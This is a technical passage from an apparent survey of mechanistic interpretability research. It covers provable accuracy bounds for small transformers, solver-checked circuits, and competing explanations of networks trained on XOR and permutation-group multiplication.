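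The looser standard has the opposite weakness. Under it, values count as equal because of their later effects, so testing the second step adds little to comparing final answers. The second step also covers attention and the neurons together, so passing the test doesn't show whether attention multiplies the waves, as the clock algorithm requires, or the neurons do the computation, as in the pizza algorithm.

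## Proving accuracy without running every input

Running a max-of-four model on all 16,777,216 inputs proves how accurate it is, but the proof is long because it checks each input separately, without using any knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues reasoned that a correct interpretation of the model should make a shorter proof possible. If the model attends to the largest number and copies it, it gets many inputs right for the same reason, so one check can cover all of those inputs.

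### Proof length, bounds and worst-case ablation

Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any weights in a model of this design, a certain calculation on those weights never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular model, and the result is a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The argument stays the same size however large the model is, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

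The aim is a short proof whose lower bound is close to the model's true accuracy. A short proof isn't enough by itself, since proving that a model is at least 0% accurate takes no steps. A mistaken interpretation of the model can lower the bound but can't make it false, because the argument holds for all weights.

A short calculation has to skip the parts of the model that the interpretation treats as unimportant, while allowing for anything those parts might do. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. Mean ablation and resampling replace an activation with an ordinary value, but worst-case ablation uses the value that does the most harm, so if the answer stays the same, the skipped part can't change it.

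In the constructed model that picks the larger of two tokens, the margin without the direct path is 1 when the tokens match, 0.88 when they are 0 and 2, and 0.6 when they differ by one. If we know only that the direct path adds between 0 and 0.5 to each logit, then at worst it adds 0.5 to a wrong answer and nothing to the right one. Every margin is still at least 0.1, so all nine answers must be right.

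If the direct path can add as much as 0.7, in the worst case the model fails on all four inputs whose tokens differ by one. The lower bound on accuracy is therefore five out of nine, or 56%. The model actually gets seven right, because its direct path happens to help on (0, 1) and (1, 2).

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such a calculation and ran them on their 151 max-of-four models. These are the average results for some of them:

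| Proof | Operations | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean plus difference" step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK table and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest check of the QK table | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

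The figure of $2^{47}$ is about 8 million operations per input, which seems high. A simple count for a model with 8,320 parameters and four positions gives about 67,000 operations per input, or $2^{40}$ in total. The cubic proof is therefore probably about 30,000 times shorter than running every input, not 4 million times as the table implies.

### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The cubic proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other that fills any remaining places.

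To see why this is enough, take an input whose largest number is 52 and whose last number is 51, with smaller numbers $x$ and $y$ in the other two places. The model is right if every wrong answer has a lower logit than 52. For one wrong answer, take its logit minus the logit for 52, and multiply the difference by the denominator of the softmax. The denominator is positive, so the sign stays the same. Leaving out the position terms, the result is a sum with a separate term for each token:

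$$c + u_x + u_y$$

Here $c$ collects the terms for 52 and 51, $u_x$ depends on $x$ but not on $y$, and $u_y$ depends on $y$ but not on $x$. The wrong answer scores lower than the correct one if the sum is negative.

Now suppose the model is right both when $x$ fills both places and when $y$ does. Then $c + 2u_x < 0$ and $c + 2u_y < 0$. Adding these and halving gives $c + u_x + u_y < 0$, so the wrong answer also has a lower logit than the right one on the original input. For example, if the model is right on 17, 17, 52, 51 and on 8, 8, 52, 51, it must also be right on 17, 8, 52, 51. The same argument works when three places are free. For the position terms, Gross and colleagues assume the most harmful token order and effect on the logits.

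There are 178,816 combinations of largest number, last number, third number and number of copies, compared with 16.8 million inputs. The calculation then counts the inputs that the successful cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 52, the last is 51, and the other three places hold one 52 and two smaller numbers. The 52 can go in any of three places, so if the check succeeds for 50 of the 52 smaller numbers, the proof covers $3 \times 50^2$ = 7,500 of the $3 \times 52^2$ = 8,112 inputs.

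In this example, only 3.8% of the checks fail, but 7.5% of the inputs remain unproved. Many of these inputs combine a number that fails with one that passes, and the model may well get them right. The calculation also lets each token push towards a different wrong answer, although the model only makes a mistake when a single wrong answer gets the highest score. For reasons like these, the cubic proof doesn't cover about 770,000 inputs that the average model gets right.

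The method is more useful when there are too many inputs to run. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 20 numbers, a task with about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ possible inputs. They estimate that running them all would take $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and shows that the models are at least 88.4% accurate on average.

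Sampling suggests that these models' true accuracy is about 99.5%, so a sample gives a closer estimate than the proof. But the proof has no sampling error, and it bounds the accuracy on each group of inputs separately, so the researchers can calculate a new bound if some groups become more common.

### Proofs with fewer cases

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it groups all the numbers that are at least a chosen gap below the largest, and assumes that attending to any of them does as much harm as attending to the worst. This works only because the QK table gives those numbers little attention. If an input contains another number inside the gap, the proof counts the model as wrong on that input.

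The average figures for the main model suggest that the gap needs to be at least three. The largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. On the same scale, three copies of a number two below the largest could favour a wrong answer by about 11, which exceeds that lead, but three copies of a number three below could favour it by only about 3.

With a gap of $g$, about $((65-g)/64)^4$ of inputs have no other number inside the gap, which is 88% for a gap of 3 and 72% for a gap of 6. A proof that used a gap of 3 throughout could therefore never match the cubic bound, however carefully it treated the remaining inputs. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by choosing the gap separately for different cases.

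The proofs also save time by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately. If done carelessly, this combines worst cases that can't happen together. In this made-up example, the effects of the direct path and the attention head both depend on the wrong answer. The direct path's effect also depends on the last token, and the attention head's effect also depends on the largest number. Each entry shows how much one part adds to the right answer's lead over the wrong answer.

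| Part of the model | Lead over wrong answer P | Lead over wrong answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last token A | −9 | 0 |
| Direct path, last token B | −7 | 4 |
| Direct path, average | −8 | 2 |
| Head, largest number C | 11 | 2 |
| Head, largest number D | 12 | 3 |

The right answer's smallest possible lead is 2, both over P (−9 + 11) and over Q (0 + 2). Taking the worst entry for each part separately gives −9 + 2 = −7, so we can't prove that the right answer wins. That calculation uses P for the direct path and Q for the head, but any one comparison involves only one of them.

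The "mean plus difference" step fixes most of the problem. For each wrong answer, we add the direct path's average to the head's worst entry, which gives −8 + 11 = 3 for P and 2 + 2 = 4 for Q. The smaller is 3. The furthest that any direct-path entry falls below its column's average is 2, for token A in the Q column. Subtracting this gives a guaranteed lead of 3 − 2 = 1, which is slightly lower than the true lead but still proves that the right answer wins.

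Each of the three quantities has 64 possible values, so this step uses tables of 4,096 entries instead of one with 262,144. It works well when the direct path varies much more with the candidate answer than with the last token, as it does in the max-of-four models. The step raises the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Other versions keep only the dominant pattern in the QK table or the direct path and bound the resulting error. Doing this crudely can bring the proven accuracy close to zero. One version that simplified the direct path using only its singular value decomposition proved an accuracy of just 0.00034%, or about 57 inputs. These are probably inputs that repeat one number, such as 52, 52, 52, 52, where attention can't go to a wrong number. There are 64 such inputs, and the models copy about seven of the smallest numbers badly, which would leave about 57.

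Bounds also tend to be tighter for models that the interpretation fits better. For one type of proof, how closely a single pattern matches a model's QK table accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound. Across types of proof, however, those that rely most on the interpretation tend to give weaker bounds, because they also discard the most detail.

Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to handle the OV table without multiplying it out. They connect this with their poor understanding of how the models copy 64 tokens through vectors of only 32 numbers. They also say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. Researchers have since used similar bounds to compare competing interpretations of networks that learn group operations.

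### Why small errors become large ones

Worst-case bounds become too loose when a proof has to combine many small errors. To bound a product of matrices with less computation, Gross and colleagues add up the largest effect each row could have, ignoring its sign. Suppose the row $(1, -1)$ multiplies a matrix whose two rows are both $(0, 5)$. The product is $(0, 0)$, so its two entries are equal, but the bound allows a difference of 5 from each row, or 10 in total. Discovering that the rows cancel would require the multiplication that the bound is meant to avoid.

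The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error grows with each matrix in a product. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and each of its entries is a sum of $32^3$ = 32,768 products. Suppose simplifying the matrices leaves an error of size $e$ in each of these products. The total error is typically about $181e$ if the signs are random, because the errors mostly cancel, but it is $32{,}768e$ if all the errors have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices one by one, the worst-case error for the QK table was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became useless.

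The actual error is small, but they found no short proof that it must be small. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't add up. If so, even a complete account of a model's main mechanism might not lead to a short proof of its accuracy.

They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates, which treat errors as independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the example above, the estimate would be about $181e$. Such an estimate is not a proof, because it could be badly wrong if the errors are correlated. Fully enumerable models are good for testing this idea because researchers can compare each estimate with the exact accuracy.

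Even the cubic proof has another gap, because it assumes exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds numbers when it runs the model. Gross and colleagues left for future work a proof that rounding makes no important difference. Running every input on the same hardware and software avoids this problem, since the answers already include the rounding.

### Checking a circuit with a solver

A researcher can use a solver instead of writing a proof by hand. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and here the conditions describe a counterexample to the claim. If the solver finds one, the claim is false, and if it shows that none exists, the claim is proved.

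Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied this to a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model learned two tasks, each with 128 possible inputs: choosing a single or double quotation mark to match an earlier one, and choosing a square or curly closing bracket. For each task, Somani extracted a circuit, a subset of the model's connections that does the task when the others are set to zero. The quotation circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six. The claims concern only which of the two candidate answers has the higher logit.

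| Property | Claim | Can running every input settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit gives the same answer as a short reference program on every input | Yes |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant parts of the input never changes the answer | Yes |
| Edge necessity | Removing any one connection changes the answer on at least one input | Yes, by repeating the runs with each connection removed |
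| Robustness | The answer stays the same if every number in the final residual vector changes by up to 0.01 | No, because there are infinitely many possible changes |

Somani acknowledges that running every input settles equivalence, and says the solver adds edge necessity and robustness. But with so few inputs, checking edge necessity takes only 384 runs for the quotation circuit and 768 for the bracket circuit, so robustness is the only one of these properties that requires more than enumeration.

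Proving that an answer is robust to small changes in the final residual vector may not require a search. If no normalisation follows that vector, the logits are a linear function of it. Let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the columns of the unembedding matrix for the chosen answer and a competing answer, and let the margin be the chosen answer's logit minus the competing answer's. If each number in the residual vector changes by at most $\epsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in $u_y - u_t$. The competing answer cannot overtake the chosen one if the margin is larger than this bound. For example, if $u_y - u_t$ is (0.5, −1.5, 2), the sum is 4, so changing each number by at most 0.01 can reduce the margin by at most 0.04.

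A solver is more useful when an interpretation has been checked only on a sample. In another of Somani's experiments, a proposed program agreed with a quotation-tracking circuit on every example in a dataset, but the solver then found a three-token input on which they disagreed: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

Edge necessity also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is as small as it could be. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show this with a small logic circuit whose output should equal $x_2$. Three of its parts compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them with XOR, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so each part counts as necessary. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the output unchanged, so the part that computes $x_2$ is enough by itself.

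Somani's original model passed all four tests on both tasks, but a second model trained with the same design did not. In the robustness check, the solver returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even when Somani reduced the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.001.

The cause was the model's normalisation step, which applies different linear formulas in different regions. The check has two parts. The first is to show that the permitted changes can't move the residual vector into another region, and the second is to prove that the answer stays the same within the original region. On those 64 inputs, the vector was so close to a boundary that the first part failed. The formulas agree at the boundary, so crossing it doesn't necessarily change the answer, and Somani found no case in which it did. A newly trained model without normalisation passed at every size of change tested.

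Somani also tried building an interpretation directly into the small model by replacing attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to choose where to attend. The model then needed more training to recover its performance. After this training in one run, the model's output probabilities were almost identical to the target probabilities, but the model no longer depended on the program.

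Somani next changed the training so that removing each replaced head would harm performance, but the computation moved to another head later in the model. The method worked only after Somani replaced that head too and penalised the model for doing well without the programs, whether they were removed one at a time or together. The final circuits passed all four tests. Comparing outputs on all 128 inputs would not have revealed the earlier failures, because the answers were right each time.

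Somani's best-known result is for a rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small. Somani removed the normalisation, replaced softmax and the usual neuron activation with simpler functions, and replaced two attention heads with programs. Somani then trained only the programs' weights. A circuit with three connections passed all four tests on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds.

The proof doesn't show that the original heads ran the installed program or that the rebuilt model depends on it, since the rebuilt model still gets 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both program heads removed. Somani also found a counterexample outside the list. Before rebuilding the model, Somani looked for exact circuits in the original trained model. The best quotation circuit had 17 connections and failed on one of 512 new prompts, while an exact bracket circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

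### Guarantees over ranges of activations

Researchers usually find circuits by fixing everything outside the circuit at zero or at its mean. Worst-case ablation can test these circuits too. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits in image-recognition networks, which were not transformers, by checking whether each circuit stayed close to the full network when the activations outside it took any value that inputs from a given continuous region can produce. Depending on the dataset, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed. When the search itself required circuits to pass this test, it found circuits of similar size that always did.

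Hadad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the input and left the rest of the network at zero. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing sample inputs matched the full network throughout a small region around those inputs, while all of the circuits chosen with a verifier did. The verified searches took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and they say that current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

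An attention pattern can look right on ordinary inputs and still change when the input is altered slightly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had given the same label because both attend from a repeated name to its first appearance. They tested whether each head's main target stays the same when every number in the token embeddings changes by up to 0.0005. One head passed on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. The difference is partly because the second head had the expected target in only 36 of the 60 sentences even without any change to the embeddings.

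These were first-layer heads, for which the method gives a strict proof. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 cases, but a result that depends on a sampled error is not a strict proof. The method also becomes less conclusive as models grow. On GPT-2 medium, it certified 41.1% of the attention targets, while a direct search found no harmful change for 90.9% of them. Each input took about 45 minutes.

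When every input can be tried, the model can produce only a finite number of residual vectors, and running every input covers them all. A certificate of this kind also covers vectors that no input produces. Covering these extra vectors can still help with rounding. Suppose a proof in exact arithmetic shows that the answer stays the same if every number in the final residual vector changes by up to 0.01. If rounding changes none of those numbers by more than that, the computer's rounding errors up to that point can't alter the answer.

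## When several readings fit the same model

When a reading passes all its tests, another reading may pass them too. Researchers seldom look for a second one, because they usually stop once they have a reading that works. If the network is small enough, a computer can test every reading of a given kind and count how many pass.

### Counting explanations of XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for small feed-forward networks rather than transformers. They trained the networks on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Their main example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and so 18 connections.

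They searched in both directions that interpretability researchers use. In the first, which starts from the network, they listed its possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For each neuron, they chose a cut-off for its activation, counted values above it as 1 and values below it as 0, and checked that the result always followed from the 0s and 1s of the neurons feeding into it.

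In the second direction, the researchers started from an algorithm, a formula for XOR, and looked for neurons whose activations could represent its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those activations with values from another input, made the corresponding change in the formula, and compared the model's answer with the formula's. A match is perfect if the answers agree after every swap.

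| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR by itself | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Every neuron behaves as a logic gate | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Places in the network for either of two formulas | Same answer after every swap | 159 |

Both formulas passed, each in more than one place. The true totals are probably higher, because the last row covers only two of the 56 ways that formulas of the permitted depth can express XOR. The search for interpretations also considered only gates that occupy a single neuron.

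A network constructed for illustration shows how one set of activations can support two formulas. It has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_2 - 2x_1 + 1)$$

Its output is $h_1 + h_2 - 2$.

| $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1, h_2$ | Output | Neurons with a cut-off of 2 | Neurons with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
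| 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With a cut-off of 2, the first neuron computes "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", the second computes "$x_2$ and not $x_1$", and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the neurons compute "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or not $x_1$", and the output is 1 unless both neurons are 1. Both readings match the neurons and the output on all four inputs.

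Swapping activations distinguishes between the two formulas. We can run the model on any of the four inputs while giving either neuron its value from any of the four, which makes 32 swaps. If an output above 0.5 counts as 1, the first formula predicts the model's answer after all 32 swaps and the second after only 12. Suppose we run (0, 0) but take the second neuron's value from (0, 1). The activations are then 1 and 3, and the output is 2, which counts as 1. The second formula predicts 0, because both activations are above its cut-off.

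So swaps can rule out a rival reading that observation alone can't, although in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, at least two formulas still fit after the swaps. As their networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches found by starting from formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

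XOR is an unusually permissive test because it has only four inputs and a one-bit answer. One in 16 of the possible functions of two bits would match it. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but that network also has only two possible answers. A task with many inputs and many possible answers should rule out more candidates, but in 2023 two teams published conflicting accounts of how networks solve one such task.

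### Multiplying permutations

The task is to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other.

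Here $ab$ means doing $b$ first, then $a$, and $b(1)$ is the place where $b$ puts the object from place 1. The order matters. If $b$ swaps places 1 and 2 and $a$ swaps places 2 and 3, then $ab$ moves the object in place 1 to place 3, but $ba$ moves it to place 2.

The disputed networks take two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and give a logit to each of the 120 possible answers $c$. There are 14,400 input pairs. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one layer of hidden neurons and no attention, so they are not transformers. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$, then applies ReLU to the sum.

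### The reading through matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the idea of addition as rotation to other groups. They used representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each group element $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, these can be rotation matrices.

We can represent each permutation of five objects by the 5-by-5 matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers in the same way. A list of five equal numbers never changes, so we can split that part off, which leaves the four-dimensional "standard" representation. It is irreducible, meaning that it can't be split further. The group has seven irreducible representations, including the sign, a single number that is 1 for permutations made from an even number of exchanges and −1 for the rest.

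According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works as follows:

1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden neurons multiply these matrices to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output weights multiply the result by $\rho(c^{-1})$ and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This gives the logit for $c$.

The last step takes the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which happens when $c = ab$. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1, so it is 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, and −1 for a permutation that moves everything.

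The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only those two patterns reduced the loss by 70%. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 contained only the standard representation, seven contained only the sign, and two were never active. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the roughly 4.79 that random guessing would give.

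Chughtai and colleagues found the same signs in networks, including some transformers, trained on seven groups. The representations a network used varied with its random starting weights.

The second step was the weak point. The product $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, and $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately explained most of the rest. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product from the activations very accurately, but they didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply two 4-by-4 matrices.

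### The reading through cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their account relies on subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups. One example is the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 1 where it is.

Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset, and the cosets divide the whole group into blocks of equal size. When the fixed element is on the left, the subgroup of 24 has five cosets, each containing the permutations that send object 1 to a particular place. When it is on the right, each of the five cosets contains the permutations that bring a particular object to place 1.

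In an example from Stander and colleagues, a neuron helps to determine whether $ab$ moves object 1 to place 5. We can describe it by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The number that depends on $a$ is the value of the place whose object $a$ moves to place 5. The number that depends on $b$ is minus the value of the place where $b$ puts object 1. The two numbers cancel exactly when these are the same place, which is when $ab$ moves object 1 to place 5.

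ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed for those cases. The pair is active exactly when $ab$ doesn't move object 1 to place 5, and it then favours the answers that don't make that move. There are 25 combinations of object and place, so 25 such pairs of neurons can eliminate every wrong answer.

Stander and colleagues searched all the subgroups for the best match to each neuron. During training, one typical neuron's activations gradually became almost constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. Most neurons in their fully trained networks were at least as regular. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup had no effect on accuracy in 126 of 128 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign.

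They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. For the standard representation $\rho$, the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus 1. The permutations that move object 1 to place 5, for example, form a coset, so the trace is also the number of such cosets that contain both $ab$ and $c$, minus 1. A network that counts shared cosets and a network that takes traces of matrices can therefore have identical logits.

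Stander and colleagues changed the networks to distinguish the readings. In the most striking test, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, expecting this to turn each noisy neuron into a cleaner switch. The average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They considered this a strange property that the matrix reading doesn't predict.

### What both readings left out

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the identity alone, so the coset reading can't be right for these networks.

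| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The effects are much the same, so the interventions aren't evidence for cosets over other mechanisms. Wu and colleagues also gave a simpler explanation of the absolute value. ReLU of $x$ equals $(x + |x|)/2$, and the $x$ parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with $|x|$ therefore roughly doubles what remains, which widens the margins of a network whose answers are already correct.

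They then combined the two readings, using finite sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. The standard representation has five such vectors, evenly spaced, one for each place, and $\rho(a)$ moves them just as $a$ moves the objects. Each hidden neuron uses two of the five, which correspond to an object and a place, as in the coset example. One further vector, the same for every neuron in the group, fixes the values $v_1$ to $v_5$ of the five places.

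When the network has a neuron for each of the 25 combinations, all with equal weight, their general formula simplifies in this case to

$$\text{logit}(c) = \text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \max\left(0,\; v_{a^{-1}(c(i))} - v_{b(i)}\right)$$

Here $b(i)$ is where $b$ puts object $i$, and $a^{-1}(c(i))$ is where object $i$ must be for $a$ to move it to $c(i)$. For the right answer, these two places are the same for every object, so the sum is zero.

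Any wrong answer is the result of doing $b$, then an extra shuffle, then $a$. If the five values all differ, the extra shuffle must move at least one object to a place with a higher value, so the sum is positive and the wrong answer gets a lower logit. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the smallest drop in the logit is 2, which happens when the shuffle exchanges two neighbouring values, so the margin is 2 on all 14,400 inputs.

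Neither earlier reading implies this result. The coset reading requires the two numbers to cancel in the right cases but doesn't specify their values, so it allows two places to have nearly equal values, which the neurons could hardly distinguish. It also specifies little about the output weights and omits the output biases, which are large in practice. It doesn't explain why each neuron contains only one irreducible representation, when a pattern that is constant on cosets normally contains several. The matrix reading describes that feature but omits what the ReLU does.

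Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have both properties exactly when they come from one of these sets of vectors, so both teams' observations were correct. Chughtai and colleagues had also been puzzled that their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The combined account explains this difference, because the smallest set for the standard representation has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, whereas the other representation needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

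### Testing the readings with accuracy bounds

Wu and colleagues then turned the coset reading and their own into proofs of minimum accuracy. Their proof first builds an ideal network that follows the reading exactly. Its margin is the same on every input, so one run is enough to find it. The proof then bounds how far the trained network's logits can be from the ideal ones and counts the inputs on which the difference is too small to change the answer.

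For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, proofs based on the coset reading gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% every time. Proofs based on the combined reading gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds. Running every input took 2.20 seconds and showed that the true accuracy was 100%.

The average combines two very different groups. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found that the vector that should have been the same for every neuron often varied, or that some of the 25 combinations were missing. Without those networks, the average bound was 91.7%. They identified the exceptions after seeing the proofs fail, so this figure isn't an independent test. Still, the proofs revealed a gap that the earlier evidence had not, since all 100 networks had both the coset and the matrix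 patterns.

The coset reading's 0% bound is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. The proof had to assume the worst case for everything the reading didn't specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of those assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A good bound is strong evidence for a reading, but a bad one may only mean that the reading is incomplete or the proof is looser than it needs to be.

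More recent theory supports part of the combined account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified network that squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU and is trained on every pair. It proves that, from almost any random start, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The neuron's input and output weights also line up in the way Wu and colleagues had observed. However, the theorem doesn't require the neurons' vectors to form a set that the representation rearranges, so it doesn't explain the cosets.

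### Whether one reading has to be right

The best argument for a single true explanation is that the network performs one definite calculation on each input, so if two readings of that calculation are incompatible, at least one is wrong. But readings can sound incompatible when they aren't. Much of the dispute over permutations came from two partial descriptions of the same neurons, and the combined account kept the observations behind both. The clock and pizza readings do conflict, because the two algorithms place the multiplication in different parts of the model.

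Méloux and colleagues use classical mechanics to illustrate the opposite view, that several explanations can be equally good. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which refer to different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, it doesn't matter which reading a researcher chooses if both predict what the model does and show how to change it. This is reasonable when the predictions are the same. The two formulas for the constructed XOR network are interchangeable for predicting its outputs, but not for predicting the effect of editing a neuron.

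Stricter tests are the third option, and they have a mixed record. Preferring the simplest reading doesn't settle much, since Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring a reading to account for all of the network's activations, with a justification for anything left out. Swaps eliminated one of the two formulas in the constructed network. Interventions can separate readings only if the readings predict different results, and those on permutation networks failed because nobody had first checked what a rival reading would predict.

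Circuits in language models aren't unique either. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that each identify the indirect object in every test sentence when the rest of the model is set to zero. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they share only 96. Chen and colleagues conclude that each such circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task.

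Another of their results complicates this conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The remaining model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Unless the 96 connections it shares with the first circuit are crucial, the second circuit seems to work well alone but not alongside the rest of the model, so its success in isolation is poor evidence of what it does in the intact model.

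Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used exhaustive testing on a smaller scale. For each of a set of two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a language model and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Replacing the activations of all 12 usually shifted the model's preference from the final answer (Scar in this example) to the intermediate one (Simba). Across three models, this shift occurred in 28 cases, and in 17 of them two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause it. This was much more common when the model's original margin was below 4 (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose that dividing line after seeing some of the data.

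## Judging how much of the model is still unexplained

An interpretation can be better than its rivals and still leave part of the model unexplained. For example, an interpretation of a max-of-four model can describe attention and copying correctly without accounting for the roughly 13,400 inputs that the model gets wrong. To decide whether the work is finished, a researcher needs some measure of what the interpretation doesn't explain.

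### Deducing the accuracy from the weights

When ARC released the AlgZoo models in January 2026, it proposed a way to measure how much of a model has been explained. ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its weights. We can make a crude estimate without any analysis. If a model chooses between ten answers, we can guess that it is right 10% of the time. A better explanation should bring the estimate closer to the true accuracy.

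"Deduces" has a strict meaning here. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that a deduced estimate may use the results of running some inputs, but may not assume that the remaining inputs behave similarly. Suppose we know nothing about a max-of-four model's structure, so we start by assuming it is right on 1 in 64 inputs. We then run 100,000 random inputs, and the model gets about 99,920 right. Sampling puts the accuracy at 99.92%. The deduced estimate rises only to about 2.1%, because we still assume 1 in 64 for the other 16.7 million inputs. The two estimates agree once we have run every input, or once we find a structural reason why the rest should be right too.

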